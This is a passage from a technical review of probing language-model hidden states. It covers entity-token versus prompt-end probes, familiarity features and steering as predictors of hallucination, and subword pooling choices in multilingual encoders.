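Few studies train the same probe at an entity's last token and at another position. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did so in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* to predict whether a model had taken a name from the prompt or from memory. They compared probes trained on the name's last token with probes trained on the first token the model generated. Their main probe learned how much weight to give each layer. The table shows its macro-F1 (the average F1 score of the two classes) and the layer it weighted most.

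| Model | Last token of the name | Layer with most weight | First generated token | Layer with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.948 | 14 | 0.919 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.958 | 14 | 0.922 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 18 | 0.912 | 21 |

A small neural network raised the scores to between 0.949 and 0.961 at the name's last token and between 0.922 and 0.933 at the first generated token. Classifiers that used only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone explains little of the result.

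The comparison is less relevant to prompts than it looks, because the name is in the model's answer. Brink and colleagues note that the first generated token is almost always the first token of the name, so they were mostly comparing the name's first token with its last, which had the advantage of coming later.

The model's familiarity with the names could also explain the higher score. In the training data, the names from memory were ones the model could recall, and the names from the prompt were ones it had failed to recall in earlier tests, so a probe could score well by detecting whether a name is familiar. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer from either source. Their probe attributed 87.1 per cent of the answers to the prompt, which counts against familiarity. But they ran that test only at the first generated token. At the name's last token, where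 the model has processed the complete name, familiarity could still account for part of the advantage.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use the same prompts, labels and kind of probe at the entity's last token and at the end of the prompt. It should also try every layer at each position, choose the best on a validation set, and report accuracy on separate test data. Fixing one layer in advance can determine which position scores higher. In Llama-3-8B, layer 14 would probably favour the entity's last token, because the activations at the end of the prompt do not yet reliably identify the entity.

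All questions about one entity must be on the same side of the train-test split. This is especially important when the name begins the prompt. The state at "France" is then identical for every question about France, so a random split would put exact copies of training vectors in the test set. A probe could score perfectly on an entity's label by memorizing one vector per country. A probe at the end of the prompt would benefit less from this flaw, because the state there changes with each question.

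The wording of the prompt creates the opposite bias. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions about capitals correctly but only 40 per cent of questions about founding dates. A probe at the end of the prompt can predict many of the errors by recognizing the type of question, without using anything about the entity. A baseline that sees only the question, with the name removed, measures how far this goes:

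$$\text{gain}_p = \text{accuracy}_p - \text{accuracy}_{\text{question only}}$$

where $p$ is the position. Comparing examples within one type of question is stricter still. Running the prompts in both orders, with the question before and after the name, would show how much of any difference comes from the causal mask. A probe that receives both states would show whether they complement each other. If it does no better than the stronger position alone, the other adds nothing that this kind of probe can use.

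Few studies meet even most of these conditions. Brink and colleagues kept whole articles out of training and included a wording baseline, but they did not probe an entity in the prompt. Yao and colleagues covered every layer and token, but in small models with invented facts. Bogdan and Lindsey read only full stops, at one layer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares several positions at the end of the prompt across middle and late layers, as well as an average over the task's words, but does not test an entity's last token. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the end of the prompt with the later step where the model chooses its answer. Its probes averaged 73.8 per cent at the end of the prompt and 71.1 per cent at the later step, so a position nearer the answer is not always easier to read.

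For now, a researcher probing for a particular label has to compare the two positions on the model being studied. This takes little compute, because one pass through the model produces the hidden states at both positions and every layer. A patching test on the same prompts can then show whether the model uses the information the better probe decodes.

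## Familiar and unfamiliar entities as a predictor of hallucination

Whether a model recognizes an entity depends on the entity rather than the question, so the last token of the name is a natural place to look for signs of recognition. Detecting unfamiliar names is useful because models hallucinate, or make fluent but false statements, most readily about obscure people and places. If a hidden state shows that a name is unfamiliar, a system could decline to answer or look up the facts before the model starts writing.

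### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$a(h) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\left(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad h \approx a(h)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

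JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero values, so only a few are active at once. Each entry of $a(h)$ is a feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The autoencoder learns without labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them. They classed entities as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Lucky guesses put some entities in the wrong group, and the risk is higher for films, which have six attributes in the data, than for players, who have three. If a model had an independent 20 per cent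 chance of guessing each attribute correctly, a film it knew nothing about would have a 34 per cent chance of counting as known, compared with 10 per cent for a player.

They then read the last token of each name. If $f_j$ is the share of entities on which feature $j$ is active, its separation score for known entities is

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

and the score for unknown entities has the opposite sign. Used as an on-off test, a feature with score $s$ has an AUROC of $(1+s)/2$, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to 0.75. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's worst score across the four types of entity and picked the feature whose worst score was highest. The two winners for Gemma 2 2B respond to names like these:

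| Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |
| San Francisco | Anthon |

The best scores in this 26-layer model rise until about layer 9 and then level off. Busigin and Pinter found that the same model takes until layer 5 to combine the pieces of a four-token word, so the signal peaks only after the name is assembled. The features that work for all four types are also concentrated in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern.

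Familiar names tend to consist of predictable tokens, so the features might track how predictable a token is rather than whether the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text in Gemma 2 2B and found correlations of 0.07 and 0.00 between the features and predictability. These low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the features are active on only about 0.5 per cent of tokens. Even if those tokens differed from the rest by a full standard deviation in predictability, the correlation would be only about 0.07. Comparing equally predictable last tokens of known and unknown names would be a stricter test.

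Another test used 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not know. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53 per cent of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6, 22 and 13 per cent, respectively. The unknown-entity feature was therefore active more often in all three models, as expected, but in Gemma 2 2B it missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of the missed songs may share a title with an older song.

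### Adding the unknown-entity direction

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state while the chat version of the model processed a question:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d$$

The test used 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate to nearly 100 per cent for every type, well above the effect of ten random features. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one example the model then invented an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not lower refusals.

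With $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the result shows that later layers respond to the direction but not that activation along it is normally that strong. Removing the direction gives better evidence about normal operation. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no component could write along it.

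Adding more of the direction does not always increase refusal. Without the direction added, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model. At $\alpha = 200$, its response was that it lacked access to the information. At 700, the output was a request for the correct spelling of the name, and at 1,000 it was a description of a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

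In the refusal test, Ferrando and colleagues changed both the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's turn, so the test does not isolate the entity position. In a second test, they changed only the last token of the name and measured how strongly later attention heads attend to the name. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B normally carry attributes, such as "Clippers" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard, to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered this attention, even for known entities, while adding the known-entity direction raised it. Across later heads in general, the drop was larger than for a random feature in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown-entity feature had this effect instead.

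### From an unfamiliar name to a refusal or an invention

When a model attends less to a name, facts about the entity may not reach the end of the prompt, but this does not determine what the model writes without them. A model trained only to continue text will usually supply something plausible. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. When they asked the question in chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

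Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference with a method that replaces the model's MLPs with more interpretable features and maps how those features influence one another. In chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known entities and known answers suppress them, so a name like "Michael Jordan" switches the refusal off. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

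This circuit can fail in two ways. The model makes up an answer about an unfamiliar name if chat training has not connected unfamiliarity to refusal, and a familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model refuse.

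The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were strong. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose these cases from the successes. But the account is consistent with the Gemma results on the main point, that whether the model recognizes a name influences whether it answers.

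Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured this link by steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction at a range of strengths. The direction was the difference between the model's average states for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones, taken at the last token of the prompt. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure or invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then invented fluent biographies. Random directions of the same length produced no refusals and made much of the output incoherent. The intervention applied to every token position, so it shows how strongly the direction can affect the model's behaviour but not where the model normally reads it.

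### A separate signal for wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. In the older chat model Gemma 2B, they measured features at the token that opens the model's turn, after the whole question. They excluded refusals and compared how active each feature was before correct and incorrect answers. The best predictor, at layer 13 of 18, reached an AUROC of 73.2 per cent. In other text, this feature responds to unknown or undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that "remains under investigation".

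The near-perfect steering result and the 73.2 don't show whether the name or the end of the prompt is the better position to read, because they come from different models and measure different things. The first measures how often a model refuses after someone adds a direction that marks unknown entities. The second measures how well an unmodified feature ranks correct answers above wrong ones among the questions the model chose to answer. Whether an answer is right can also vary between questions about the same entity, and the state at a name that precedes the question can't reflect that difference. Leaving out refusals also removes the easiest cases, since the model has already declined many questions about unfamiliar names. It refused nearly all questions about players, so that entity type dropped out altogether. Comparing the positions would require scoring the entity features on the same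 answers, which Ferrando and colleagues do not report.

### Predicting how much a model knows about an entity

A better test of the entity position predicts accuracy from the name alone. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name. They averaged the hidden states of the name's last token over three layers about three-quarters of the way up, after rescaling, and trained a probe

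$$\hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is that average, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\hat y$ estimates the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly. They used 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities absent from its training data.

Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the prediction's correlation with actual accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. A similar probe predicted the share of true claims in biographies that two of the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the score for those entities rose.

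A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in accuracy between entities. The probe gives one estimate per entity, so it cannot identify which questions the model will get wrong. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67 per cent of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, and 74 per cent of the claims in its biography of him were true. A perfect probe would return 0.67 for Washington without identifying which third of the answers were wrong.

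### Popularity and the look of a name

Popular entities appear more often in training text, so popularity could produce both the familiarity signal and the correct answers. The number of Wikipedia page views predicted accuracy much less well than the probe did, with correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32. This sets a limit on how much of the probe's success page views could explain. Let $r_{fa}$ be the correlation of the probe's score with accuracy and $r_{pa}$ that of page views with accuracy. Whatever the correlation between the score and page views, the partial correlation of the score with accuracy, holding page views fixed, satisfies

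$$r_{fa \cdot p} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{r_{fa}^2 - r_{pa}^2}{1 - r_{pa}^2}}$$

For Llama 2 7B, $r_{fa} = 0.64$ and $r_{pa} = 0.27$, so the bound is 0.60. Adjusting linearly for page views would therefore remove almost none of the relationship.

But raw page views are a crude measure of popularity, because a few celebrities dominate them. On a logarithmic scale, page views alone predicted the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies about as well as the probe did, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.66 respectively.

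In a Polish study of graded popularity, Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten levels of page views on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names. A probe at the last token of the prompt learned to separate the most popular entities from invented ones. In the Bielik and PLLuM models, which have had extra training on Polish text, the probe's score rose with popularity among real entities, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation never exceeded 0.11, whatever the model's size.

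Comparisons of two models before and after training on Polish text suggest that exposure is the reason. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1 8B. So the signal reflects the text a particular model was trained on, which page views only approximate. Familiarity also helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after adjustment for page views and entity type.

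Spelling is another confound, most serious at the name itself. Invented names are unusual strings, and obscure names often split into more tokens. A classifier that used only the characters of the Polish names distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79. The probes on the largest model of each family scored 0.86 to 0.93, so they used more than spelling, but spelling alone could account for most of their improvement over chance.

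### Familiar names and false answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), an earlier study of four Bielik models, shows most directly how much familiarity can differ from truth. Brzezinka asked the models who or what an entity was, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four entity types. Activations at the last token of the name separated the three groups slightly better than those at the last token of the prompt. The main results still use the last token of the prompt, because an unusual string of subwords can disturb the activations at the name regardless of familiarity.

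Comparing famous with obscure real names avoids using invented ones. A measure of how widely activity is spread across an MLP's neurons, which needs no labels, scored 0.97 to 1.00 on this comparison for athletes. It scored lower, at 0.70 to 0.82, when telling obscure athletes from invented ones. Such a monitor therefore detects that a name is unfamiliar, but is a poor guide to whether the person exists.

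The table compares the probe with the models' answers about the 42 famous athletes. An athlete counts as correct only if all five sampled answers pass. The lenient standard allows omissions and answers that are cut short.

| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | Correct, strict standard | Correct, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
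| 7B | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model distinguishes the famous athletes almost perfectly, yet when it identifies an athlete correctly, it tends to add invented achievements. The signal also hardly ever led to refusals, with only two in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, so the prompt wording does not rule out refusals.

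A high AUROC for predicting errors can hide this gap. Take the 11B model under the lenient standard, where 9 of the 42 famous athletes have at least one bad answer, and add 42 unfamiliar athletes about whom every answer is wrong. A detector that flags only the unfamiliar names catches 42 of the 51 errors and raises no false alarms:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{42}{51} - 0\right) \approx 0.91$$

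The same detector performs at chance on the famous athletes. When Brzezinka trained probes to separate good from bad answers within that group, scores in the better-balanced comparisons ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. With shuffled labels, the scores were still 0.67 to 0.82, because the method picks the best layer. Anyone who reports that a familiarity signal predicts hallucination should therefore give the result for familiar entities separately.

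### Two positions, two predictions

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) read Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters at both the name and the position just before the answer. They wanted to know whether a model that lacks information about a person could fall back on a vaguer but true statement, as a careful speaker would. Asked where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born, such a speaker might say "a region in Australia" instead of naming a town.

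Their unknown entities were invented names that resemble the real ones. In a sample checked against the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name at most twice. At the last subword of the name, a linear probe distinguished real from invented entities with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best at layers just before the middle of the network. A language model wrote the invented names, so they may share a style that a probe can detect. A classifier given only the characters would show how well spelling alone separates the two groups.

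A second probe, at the position before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to name something specific or stay generic. It was at chance in the early layers and became accurate in the later ones. Together, the two probes show that information about both the entity and the coming answer is present before the answer begins. Their scores do not show which position is better, because the probes predict different things.

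The models overwhelmingly gave specific answers about invented people as well as real ones, and the larger models assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct generic one. These are base models without chat training, so little in their training would have taught them to give generic answers about unfamiliar people.

### From familiarity to truth in five cases

First, the inference fails when the entity is familiar but the attribute is unknown. Examples include the invented Karpathy paper and the titles falsely attributed to famous Polish athletes. According to Brzezinka, the signal can show that the name "Roman Lewandowicz" is unfamiliar to a model, but not whether the model is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a false championship. Such errors are the hardest for a reader to notice because the surrounding facts are right.

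The monitor can make the opposite mistake, flagging a correct answer, when the entity is obscure but the attribute is guessable. The model may correctly guess a stranger's country from the sound of the name, one of the cues that Saynova and colleagues separated from recall. A generic answer about Allan Peiper can also be a correct guess. How much this matters depends on the questions, since country and profession are often guessable from a name while dates of birth almost never are. A user may not want even a correct guess, so whether flagging one counts as a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose.

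When two people share a name and the identifying words come after it, the causal mask prevents the model from using those words to tell them apart at the name. If "Michael Jordan" is familiar because of the athlete, the familiarity signal won't flag an error about the statistician of the same name. Putting the description first may let the model distinguish them at the name, but none of these studies tests whether the signal then depends on the person or only on the name.

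Models can confuse two familiar entities even when their names differ. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of cases when they had to answer with only a name. In many of these cases, the model gave correct answers about the relevant facts when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues did not read the models' hidden states, but a signal that marks both scientists as familiar could not have flagged these errors.

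A misspelling makes a name less familiar to a model without removing what the model knows about the entity. "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature, but a model may well still understand who is meant, since Kaplan and colleagues could often recover the correct word from the last token of a misspelled one. Flagging the name as unknown would then block a good answer. But a similar change can also turn a real title into one that does not exist, such as "20 Angry Men", where a flag is useful. One could separate the two cases by misspelling several hundred known names, asking the model about them, and counting how often it answers correctly while the feature is active.

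### What a monitor at the name would miss

A perfect familiarity monitor would let Bielik-11B answer every question about the 42 famous athletes, even though the model gave at least one bad answer about 9 of them by the lenient standard and 23 by the strict one. The monitor also cannot respond to text that follows the name. If a user mentions an obscure person and then adds a document, the model may copy the right answer from the document while the state at the first mention still marks the person as unfamiliar.

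The name also does not determine what the model will do. In the graded study, Gemma-4-12B refused 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but 3 per cent of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a tendency to refuse biographical questions, in addition to the familiarity signal.

Long answers are a further difficulty because the model introduces names, dates and citations that were not in the question. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to score each token of the answer as the model writes it. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so the method does not depend on choosing the last one. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and 0.90 with small additions to the model's weights. Semantic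 entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

The labels came from a language model with web search. It agreed with a human annotator on 84 per cent of a sample of 50 and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of correct entities in a separate test. The probes also learn whether an entity is supported where it appears, which is different from whether it is familiar. The difference matters for errors like the Karpathy paper, where a real and famous title is attached to the wrong author.

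A probe that reads the answer has nothing to score until the model starts writing. A monitor that reads the entity's name can send an unfamiliar entity to a search engine before the model starts answering. Using both would catch more errors, provided each has its own threshold, set separately on questions about familiar and unfamiliar entities.

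## First, last or averaged subwords in encoder models

Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so their architecture gives no reason to prefer a word's last subword. The choice of subword can still greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In one encoder, a probe for the grammatical case of Finnish nouns was right 33 per cent of the time when it used the first subword and 91 per cent when it used the last.

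That result comes from *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021), which compares nine ways of pooling, or turning the vectors of a word's subwords into one. Until then, researchers had mostly chosen a method by habit. The original BERT paper used the first subword for named-entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying names, without testing alternatives. In *FLERT* (2020), for example, the tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into three pieces and the classifier reads only the first, `E`. But FLERT fine-tunes the whole model, so the model can learn to gather information about the name at `E`, whereas a probe is trained on a model whose weights stay fixed.

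### Nine ways to pool

Ács and colleagues used two 12-layer multilingual encoders, mBERT (2018) and XLM-RoBERTa (2019). Fourteen of their tasks cover morphology (grammatical features such as the case of a noun or the form of a verb) in Arabic, Czech, English, Finnish, French and German. For part of speech and named entities, they added Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. No target word in the morphology test sets appeared in training.

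For a word at positions $s$ to $e$, with $k$ subwords, the simpler choices are:

| Choice | Vector for the word |
|---|---|
| First | $h_s$ |
| Last | $h_e$ |
| Last two | $[h_{e-1};\, h_e]$, one after the other |
| First and last | $w\,h_s + (1-w)\,h_e$, with $w$ learned |
| Sum | $\sum_{i=s}^{e} h_i$ |
| Average | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=s}^{e} h_i$ |
| Maximum | the largest value in each dimension |

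The other two methods train an extra network together with the probe. Attention pooling scores each subword, converts the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and takes $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. The LSTM method runs a small recurrent network over the subwords in both directions and passes its final states to the probe. Both methods can learn more of the task themselves because they train more parameters, about 77,000 for attention pooling and 330,000 for the LSTM, compared with 40,000 for the plain probe.

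### Grammar, part of speech and names

Ács and colleagues compared all nine methods at layer 6. The table gives their average accuracies over tasks or languages, with the mBERT figure before the XLM-RoBERTa figure.

| Pooling | Morphology | Part of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.0 / 74.7 | 94.4 / 95.0 | 92.5 / 89.8 |
| Last | 87.0 / 87.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 | 92.1 / 89.4 |
| Average | 84.8 / 86.7 | 96.0 / 96.5 | 92.7 / 90.3 |
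| Attention | 87.5 / 88.2 | 95.8 / 96.4 | 92.4 / 89.5 |
| LSTM | 85.6 / 86.6 | 96.2 / 96.7 | 92.7 / 90.4 |

For morphology, the last subword beat the first in every task except Arabic noun case. The largest gaps were in Finnish and Czech, which have the richest inflection of the six languages. Attention pooling beat the last subword by less than a point. Averaging was usually close behind but sometimes did much worse. For the gender of Czech adjectives in mBERT, it scored 63 per cent, against 77 for the last subword.

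The part-of-speech result depends heavily on Korean, where mBERT scored 84.8 per cent with the first subword and 93.6 with the last. Without Korean, mBERT's average gap between the two shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.2. XLM-RoBERTa's gap is still 0.6 points without Korean, largely because of Chinese and Japanese, where its tokenizer often makes the first "subword" an empty start-of-word marker.

For names the order reverses, and the first subword beat the last in all 18 comparisons, though never by more than 0.7 points. Ács and colleagues call the first subword the best choice for this task, but in their own results averaging the subwords matched or beat it in 17 of the 18. The evidence for avoiding the last subword is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing the first.

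### Why position matters without a mask

In an encoder, as in a decoder, a subword's hidden state starts from its own embedding and gets information about the rest of the word only through attention. Without a causal mask, a word's first subword can attend to the later ones, but it may not gather their information. BERT's training does little to encourage this, because the model mostly learns to predict tokens replaced by a mask symbol, and gathering a visible word's suffix at its first subword doesn't directly help with that.

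The Finnish word *talossa* ("in the house") consists of *talo* and the case ending *-ssa*. If the tokenizer splits it there, the embedding of `ssa` is almost enough to identify the case before the first layer has run, while the embedding of `talo` contains no information about it. The last subword's advantage over the first in predicting case should then be largest in the lower layers and shrink as attention moves information about the ending to the first subword.

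Ács and colleagues found this pattern when they compared first and last subwords at every layer. In the lower layers, the last subword was up to eight times as accurate for Finnish case. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the first subword scored at most 12.5 per cent there, close to chance for 12 cases. By layer 6 the ratio had fallen to 2.7 in mBERT and 1.9 in XLM-RoBERTa. The gap kept narrowing in higher layers, but the last subword stayed ahead in nearly all the morphology tasks, and for Korean parts of speech it beat the first subword at every layer of both models.

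A larger follow-up makes it unlikely that this is an accident of a few languages. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, probed the same two encoders on 247 tasks in 42 languages, covering case, gender, number and tense. For each task they tried the first and last subwords and kept whichever did better on development data, which was the last subword for 98 per cent of tasks. Their probe learned how much weight to give each layer, so it could rely on the upper layers, where the first subword has had the most opportunity to take in information from the rest of the word. However, the 98 per cent figure doesn't measure how much better the last subword did.

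They also trained a network that read sentences character by character in both directions. The last character was the better choice in 82 per cent of tasks. This network had no pretraining, so at least part of the preference probably comes from where in a word grammar is marked in these languages.

Context explains some of the exceptions. When Acs and colleagues hid the target word, accuracy fell only from 90.4 to 75.8 per cent in mBERT and from 91.8 to 80.0 in XLM-RoBERTa, so much of the information was available from the surrounding words. For Arabic noun case, the preceding word was more informative than the noun itself. The first subword is next to that word, which may be why it performed best there in 2021. In Hindi, the word after a noun often determines its case, so the last subword could perform best because it is next to that word, not because of suffixes.

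### Do capitals explain the result for names?

Judging by a rough check of the 2021 results, capital letters can't be the main reason names are easiest to recognize from their beginnings. The first subword's average lead over the last is about 0.4 points in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have no capitals, and about the same in the other five languages.

A better guess is that the last piece of an inflected name is less informative because it may be a case ending shared with thousands of ordinary words. Korean, which attaches grammatical particles to the ends of nouns, has the largest gap for names in both models. But these differences are small, so I would not rely much on any explanation of them.

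### Languages that put grammar at the front

If the last subword has an advantage because of suffixes, the first subword should have the advantage in languages that inflect with prefixes. Swahili is an obvious test case. *AfroMT* (2021) gives the example of *kitabu* ("book") and *vitabu* ("books"), which differ at the beginning. Swahili is a Bantu language, and Bantu nouns fall into 15 to 20 classes marked by prefixes, according to *Zero-Shot Morphological Discovery in Low-Resource Bantu Languages* (2026). Other words in the sentence carry matching prefixes.

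Neither study by Ács and colleagues included a strongly prefixing language. In 2021 they named Indonesian and Swahili as languages to try next, but the 42 languages in their 2023 study include no Bantu language. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven encoders on six African languages, including Swahili, Luganda and isiXhosa, but always used the first subword.

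The missing experiment would probe Swahili nouns for singular and plural at the first and last subwords in every layer. Better results at the first subword in the lower layers would support the suffix explanation. If the last subword still did better, encoders would seem to gather information at the ends of words regardless of where the grammatical marking is, much as one diffusion model without a causal mask concentrates facts at the end of a name.

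Names need separate testing. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022) reports that isiXhosa and isiZulu nouns for people take prefixes such as *um-* in the singular and *aba-* in the plural. The first subword in these languages may contain the prefix and little of the name, so reading names from their first subword could work badly.

### What a byte-level model adds

In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Dang, Raviv and Galke compared the last position with the average in mT5 and ByT5, two models with the same basic architecture and training data. Both have an encoder that reads the whole sentence, but mT5 uses subwords, while ByT5 reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The probes covered 43 of the tasks from the 2023 study, in 17 languages.

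| Model | Last position | Average |
|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 82.57% | 75.28% |
| ByT5 | 82.86% | 76.40% |

In mBERT, the last subword might do best merely because its embedding is a recognizable suffix, not because the model has combined information from several subwords. The ByT5 result is less open to this explanation because a single byte gives a probe much less information. In Russian, the last byte is half a letter, and in Hindi a third of one. If the last byte still represents a word's grammar better than the average of all its bytes, the model has probably brought information from the rest of the ending to that position. Consistent with this, accuracy in ByT5 rises sharply after the embeddings and takes more layers to build up than in mT5. But some endings, such as Spanish *-o* and *-a*, are a single letter, so the last byte alone may be enough to identify them.

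The direction of the gap is more convincing than its size. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and some scores look like experimental failures. With mT5, the probe for Hindi noun case was 13 per cent accurate on a two-class task, far worse than guessing. One such failure lowers a 43-task average by nearly two points, so four in the subword-averaging results would be enough to produce the whole gap. They do not report subword averaging's score on each task, so this possibility cannot be ruled out. In the 2021 comparison, subword averaging trailed the last subword in morphology by only 0.7 to 2.2 points.

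### Evidence from newer encoders

Most of this evidence comes from models designed between 2018 and 2021. McCarthy (2026), in *LAMB*, reports a 2025 comparison in which Hudspeth and colleagues tested Latin encoders on texts of a different kind from the training texts.

| Task | First | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 79.36 | 80.16 | 77.64 |
| Named entities | 35.50 | 38.39 | 36.96 |

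The last subword again scores highest for morphology, but it beats the first by less than a point, even though Latin is as heavily suffixing as Czech. It also scores highest for names, contrary to the 2021 result. Scores this low on unfamiliar texts are weak grounds for overturning that result, but the first subword clearly isn't always best for names.

The tokenizer can also change which method ranks best. When Hudspeth and colleagues split words at grammatical boundaries before tokenizing them, averaging became the best choice for names. LAMB, a Latin encoder based on the newer ModernBERT design, uses this type of tokenizer. The six most frequent tokens in its training text are the word continuations `a`, `e`, `i`, `o`, `is` and `um`. The last subword of a Latin name will so often be only a grammatical ending, which is well suited to identifying the name's case but poorly suited to identifying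 whose name it is.

Recent probing studies use different methods. Aduah and Meyer read the first subword. Li and Subramani read the last, including in the encoders BERT and DeBERTa. They justify this with research on decoders, where the causal mask is a reason to read the last subword, but encoders have no causal mask. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) averages the subword vectors when it probes XLM-RoBERTa for features such as grammatical person.

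These choices can affect conclusions about layers as well as scores. Aduah and Meyer find that part-of-speech information is weak in early layers and strongest in the middle and later ones. Because they use first-subword pooling, some of that rise may come from the first subword's representation gradually taking in information from the rest of the word. The pixel-model study, which averages subwords, finds high accuracy in XLM-RoBERTa from the early layers. The studies also differ in tasks and languages, so pooling may not explain the different results, but neither study used the second pooling method needed to rule it out.

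### Whole texts in PoolBench

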